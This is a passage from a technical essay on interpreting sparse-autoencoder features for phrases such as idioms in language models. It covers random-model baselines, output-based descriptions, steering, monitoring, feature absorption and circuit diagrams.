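High scores can also occur when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. Unlike in EleutherAI's comparison with a random SAE, the SAE here is trained normally and only the language model is random.

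In many settings, features from the random models had fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred scored close to chance. High scores therefore seem to require consistent input but not a trained model.

Even in a random model, "bucket" always starts from the same embedding, and part of this vector remains in the residual stream. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "bucket", and a describing model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found evidence that such simple features are common in random models. They used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one vocabulary item has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is divided equally among eight items has an entropy of 3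 bits. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models than in the trained ones, and it increased in later layers only in the trained models.

Entropy can't distinguish phrase features from single-token features. A feature that activates on "bucket" only when it follows "kicked the" has an entropy of 0, just like a feature that activates on "bucket" in any context. Some of the low-entropy features in the random models could therefore be phrase features.

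This is plausible because attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at "bucket". If a phrase is frequent in the SAE's training text, the same mixture recurs often enough that the SAE could learn a feature for it. Dooms and Wilhelm make this argument about common sequences in general. Heap and colleagues don't test whether it holds for phrases.

A high score for the description "kicked the bucket" doesn't show that the language model learned to treat the phrase as a unit. The test set for "kick the bucket" can show that the feature needs the whole phrase, but a feature from a random model might pass the tests of wording too. We could train another SAE on a randomised copy of the model and run the same tests on its closest matching feature to find out what training contributed. Comparing the figurative sentence about an illness with the literal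 one about a barn would be especially informative. A random model might distinguish the two sentences because their words differ, but we wouldn't expect it to treat "After a long illness" and other figurative contexts alike.

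## What does this mean for predicting, steering and monitoring a model with features?

To predict or change a model's next words, we need to know which words a feature makes more likely when it is active. Knowing exactly which phrase activates the feature doesn't tell us this. The activating phrase and the words the feature makes more likely are easy to confuse because they can belong to the same expression.

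### Activated by one part of a phrase, producing the rest

Feature 91 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "on" and certain verbs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". They give four examples of how the model continued a text after the feature became active:

| The text so far ends with | The model continues with |
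|---|---|
| "shall be conducted on" | "the basis of the results" |
| "in NGC 5286 on" | "the basis of their color" |
| "is proposed" | "The mechanism is based on" |
| "were identified" | "using the 2MASS survey" |

In the first two rows, "on" activates the feature and the model outputs "the basis of". In the third row, "based on" appears only after the model has started a new sentence. The last continuation contains neither phrase, but it does contain "using", which also introduces the basis for something.

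Feature 91 and the made-up feature from earlier sections, which is active on "of" once the model has read "on the basis of", could both easily get the label "on the basis of". But feature 91 is active before the model has reached "the basis of", so it probably isn't a phrase feature for that expression by the definition in the first section.

A list of likely next tokens might not reveal its role either, because the next token after "on" is just "the". Golimblevskaia and colleagues looked further ahead by having the model generate 15 tokens per text. This takes a lot of computation, since each generated token needs a forward and a backward pass. They found that in later layers, most of a feature's influence is on the first generated token, but some features affect several. These results are attributions computed with the attention weights held fixed, so they don't show what the model would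 write without the feature.

A feature in Gemma-2-9B has a similar mismatch. Its label describes scientific terminology, but its weights predict "among" as the next token. The label could accurately describe the texts that activate the feature and still be useless for predicting the next token.

Such mismatches are possible because a feature's encoder direction, which determines when it is active, can differ from its decoder direction, which determines what it contributes. In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The values in Llama-3.1-8B were well below those in Gemma.

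Liu and Deng also multiplied each decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into a score, or logit, for every vocabulary item. They counted a feature as having a clear output meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models met these criteria.

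That share depends heavily on the thresholds, which were the median values in one layer of each model. For Gemma-2-9B, looser thresholds raised the share from 25.6% to 50.5%, and stricter ones lowered it to 10.0%. The spelling criterion also doesn't suit a feature like 4542, which favours words with different spellings, such as "advised" and "conceivable".

For the features that passed, the predictions from the weights held up well. Liu and Deng set each feature to zero where it was most active and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for features of similar size without a clear output meaning. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.8 cuts the token's odds by more than half.

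### Descriptions based on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active in sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", in which the first word is part of the input and the second is part of the output.

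They describe a feature's effect on the model's output in two ways. VocabProj uses the same multiplication as Liu and Deng and gives the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens to a language model, which writes the description. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most. Both need far less computation than searching a large collection of texts for passages that activate the feature.

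The descriptions then had to pass two tests:

- For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation.
- For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge saw the three sets of texts and had to pick the one that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

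Descriptions from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those from VocabProj and TokenChange usually did better on the output test. Descriptions that combined all three sources generally beat those from any single source on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combinations improved on the next best single method by 6% to 10%. The main exception was for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, where a more elaborate input-based method remained best on the input test.

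The improvement on the input test is less informative about phrases than it seems. If the description of feature 4542 were "the word 'is'", a single "it is" among the five sentences could be enough to pass the test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions do well because they give the writing model more chances to include an activating token.

They also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B:

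| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison shows that two descriptions of the same feature can both be accurate and still differ. It doesn't measure how common bad labels are, because it included only descriptions that had passed both tests.

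Output descriptions also handle phrases poorly, because VocabProj and TokenChange both list single tokens. A feature that helps the model write "in spite of" might appear as "spite", or as three words whose order the describing model has to guess. CircuitLens is better suited to such features because it has the model being studied write several words.

### Steering

To steer a model, researchers set a feature to a chosen value, usually a high one, while the model writes. Suppose we want more sentences with "as a function of". One SAE for Qwen-2.5-3B has a feature labeled "the phrase 'as a function of' in contexts of measurement and analysis". The feature is an example in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which studies how the interpretability of SAEs relates to their usefulness for steering.

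If this feature is active on "of", after the model has processed the whole phrase, amplifying it should make words that often come next, such as "time" or "temperature", more likely. The model might not write "as a function of" any more often, even if the label is correct. This is an inference from how models process text, and amplifying the feature would test it. We also shouldn't rely on the word "phrase" in a label, because another label in the same study is "the phrase 'action' in mathematical and theoretical contexts", which names only one word.

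Some broader evidence suggests that good input descriptions don't identify good features for steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. A feature's layer may partly explain this. Features in early layers are often easy to describe by single tokens, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that these features rarely contribute directly to the output.

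It also matters where we amplify the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues held it at a high value on every token, whereas feature 91 is normally active only at points like "on" or "is proposed". Amplifying it everywhere would also favour "basis" where the word makes no sense. It would probably be better to amplify features that help write a phrase only after words that normally activate them, and to compare the results with amplification at random positions.

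Steering a feature can have a weak effect even when its description is right. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that steering a single transcoder feature rarely changes the output much, which they attribute to redundancy in the model. In the output test, descriptions of SAE features from MLP layers reached only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for those from the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which could make their features harder to steer.

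Steering several features together may work better than steering one. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues found groups of features that are active together for a concept, such as a country, or for a relation, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced answers that fitted the amplified concept or relation instead of the one in the prompt. Amplifying a concept group and a relation group together produced answers that fitted both. A phrase might also depend on several features, but these experiments did not test fixed expressions.

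### Monitoring

A monitor that reads a feature at only one position can easily miss a phrase. In "my uncle kicked the bucket yesterday", a feature for the idiom may be active only at "bucket". If the text is complete, taking the feature's highest value over the full text solves this problem.

If the model is still writing, the monitor can detect the phrase only after its last word. A feature like 91 could give an earlier but less reliable warning. In two of the four examples above, the model went on to write "the basis of", and in the other two it wrote something else. We can't estimate the rate of false alarms from four chosen examples, but they show that the feature's activity doesn't guarantee a particular phrase.

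Choosing a feature for a monitor by its label is also risky. He et al. discuss a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. The feature did not activate on any texts written to fit this label, so a monitor based on it could miss the texts it was meant to detect.

Features that seem never to activate may still do so on the right prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that Neuronpedia classified as "dead", meaning that no text in its collection had activated them, and used the output descriptions to write new prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLP layers. Of the features that activated, 73% did so on a prompt with only a start marker and one token.

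### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Because of feature absorption, a feature for dying can fail to activate on "kicked the bucket" when the idiom has its own feature. *A is for Absorption* studies this problem in SAEs. We can see why training might encourage absorption by comparing the idiom with "passed away".

Suppose the model's vector after "passed away" is d, which represents dying. After "kicked the bucket" it is d + k, where k represents whatever is particular to the idiom. Both d and k have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. An SAE whose decoder directions also have length 1 could represent the idiom in two ways:

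| | Value of the "dying" feature | Value of the idiom feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, with decoder directions d and k | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption, with decoder directions d and (d + k)/√2 | 0 | √2 | 1.41λ |

Both ways reconstruct d + k exactly, but absorption has the smaller penalty. Under a top-k rule, it also uses one feature instead of two. The SAE can implement absorption by giving the "dying" feature an encoder direction of d − k, so that the feature's activation is 1 on "passed away" and 0 on the idiom. This calculation shows why training can favor absorption, but not how often absorption happens.

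An activation map of the "dying" feature would highlight "away" but not "bucket", even though the model represents dying equally strongly in both cases. A missing highlight therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent. A linear probe in direction d would still detect dying at "bucket", since d · (d + k) = 1. A monitor could also combine the general feature with the specific features that take its place, if we know which ones do.

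Absorption also affects interventions. Setting the "dying" feature to zero would change nothing at "bucket", because it is already zero there. Setting the idiom feature to zero would remove both d and k. *A is for Absorption* uses this kind of ablation to examine a feature's effect on the rest of the model's computation. In our example, ablation would show that a feature active only on "kicked the bucket" also contributes the general concept of dying. A label based on the idiom would correctly describe when the feature activates but leave out part of its effect on the output.

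### Circuit diagrams

Researchers also use features to draw diagrams of how a model arrives at an output. Each node is a feature at one token position, and the edges show how much one node contributes to another. For transcoder features at the same position, Golimblevskaia and colleagues calculate this as

contribution = (earlier feature's value) × (its decoder direction · later feature's encoder direction)

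A refined version also accounts for the layers between the two features. In both versions, a diagram that includes only such edges omits what the earlier words of a phrase contribute. In the made-up "New York" example from the first section, each word adds 3 to the feature and the bias is −4. The feature's node is at "York", and the diagram shows only the 3 from that word. A reader would calculate 3 − 4 = −1 and conclude that the feature is inactive, although its actual value is 2. An edge through attention from "New" adds the missing 3.

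This edge shows where the information came from, but not that the feature needs both words. Two edges of 3 would look the same if the bias were −2, but then either word would be enough to activate the feature. So the diagram should include the bias, or the feature's value when we replace each word and when we replace both. For a feature active on "mayor" in "the New York mayor", we may also have to follow the edges back another step, through "York", to find the whole name.

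A diagram with fixed attention weights has no edge for a feature's influence on where attention heads attend, so it can't show a feature at "York" directing a head towards "New". Liu and Deng identified features that should strongly influence where the next layer's heads attend. They removed each one and measured how far the relevant head's attention shifted, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The median shift was between 0.010 and 0.246, depending on the model and layer, compared with at most 0.0017 for other features of similar size.

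A diagram also describes only one text, and the model may compute the same feature differently in other texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped texts by how the model computed a feature and found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, 4.5 in layer 7 and 2.95 in layer 21. These averages depend on the grouping settings, but a diagram for "New York" in one sentence may not apply to every sentence in which that feature is active.

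For a feature like 91, the edges to later words matter as much as those from earlier ones. If we draw it only as a node at "on", it looks like a feature for a preposition. Edges from "conducted" would show what leads to its activation, and edges to "the basis of" would show what it helps the model produce.
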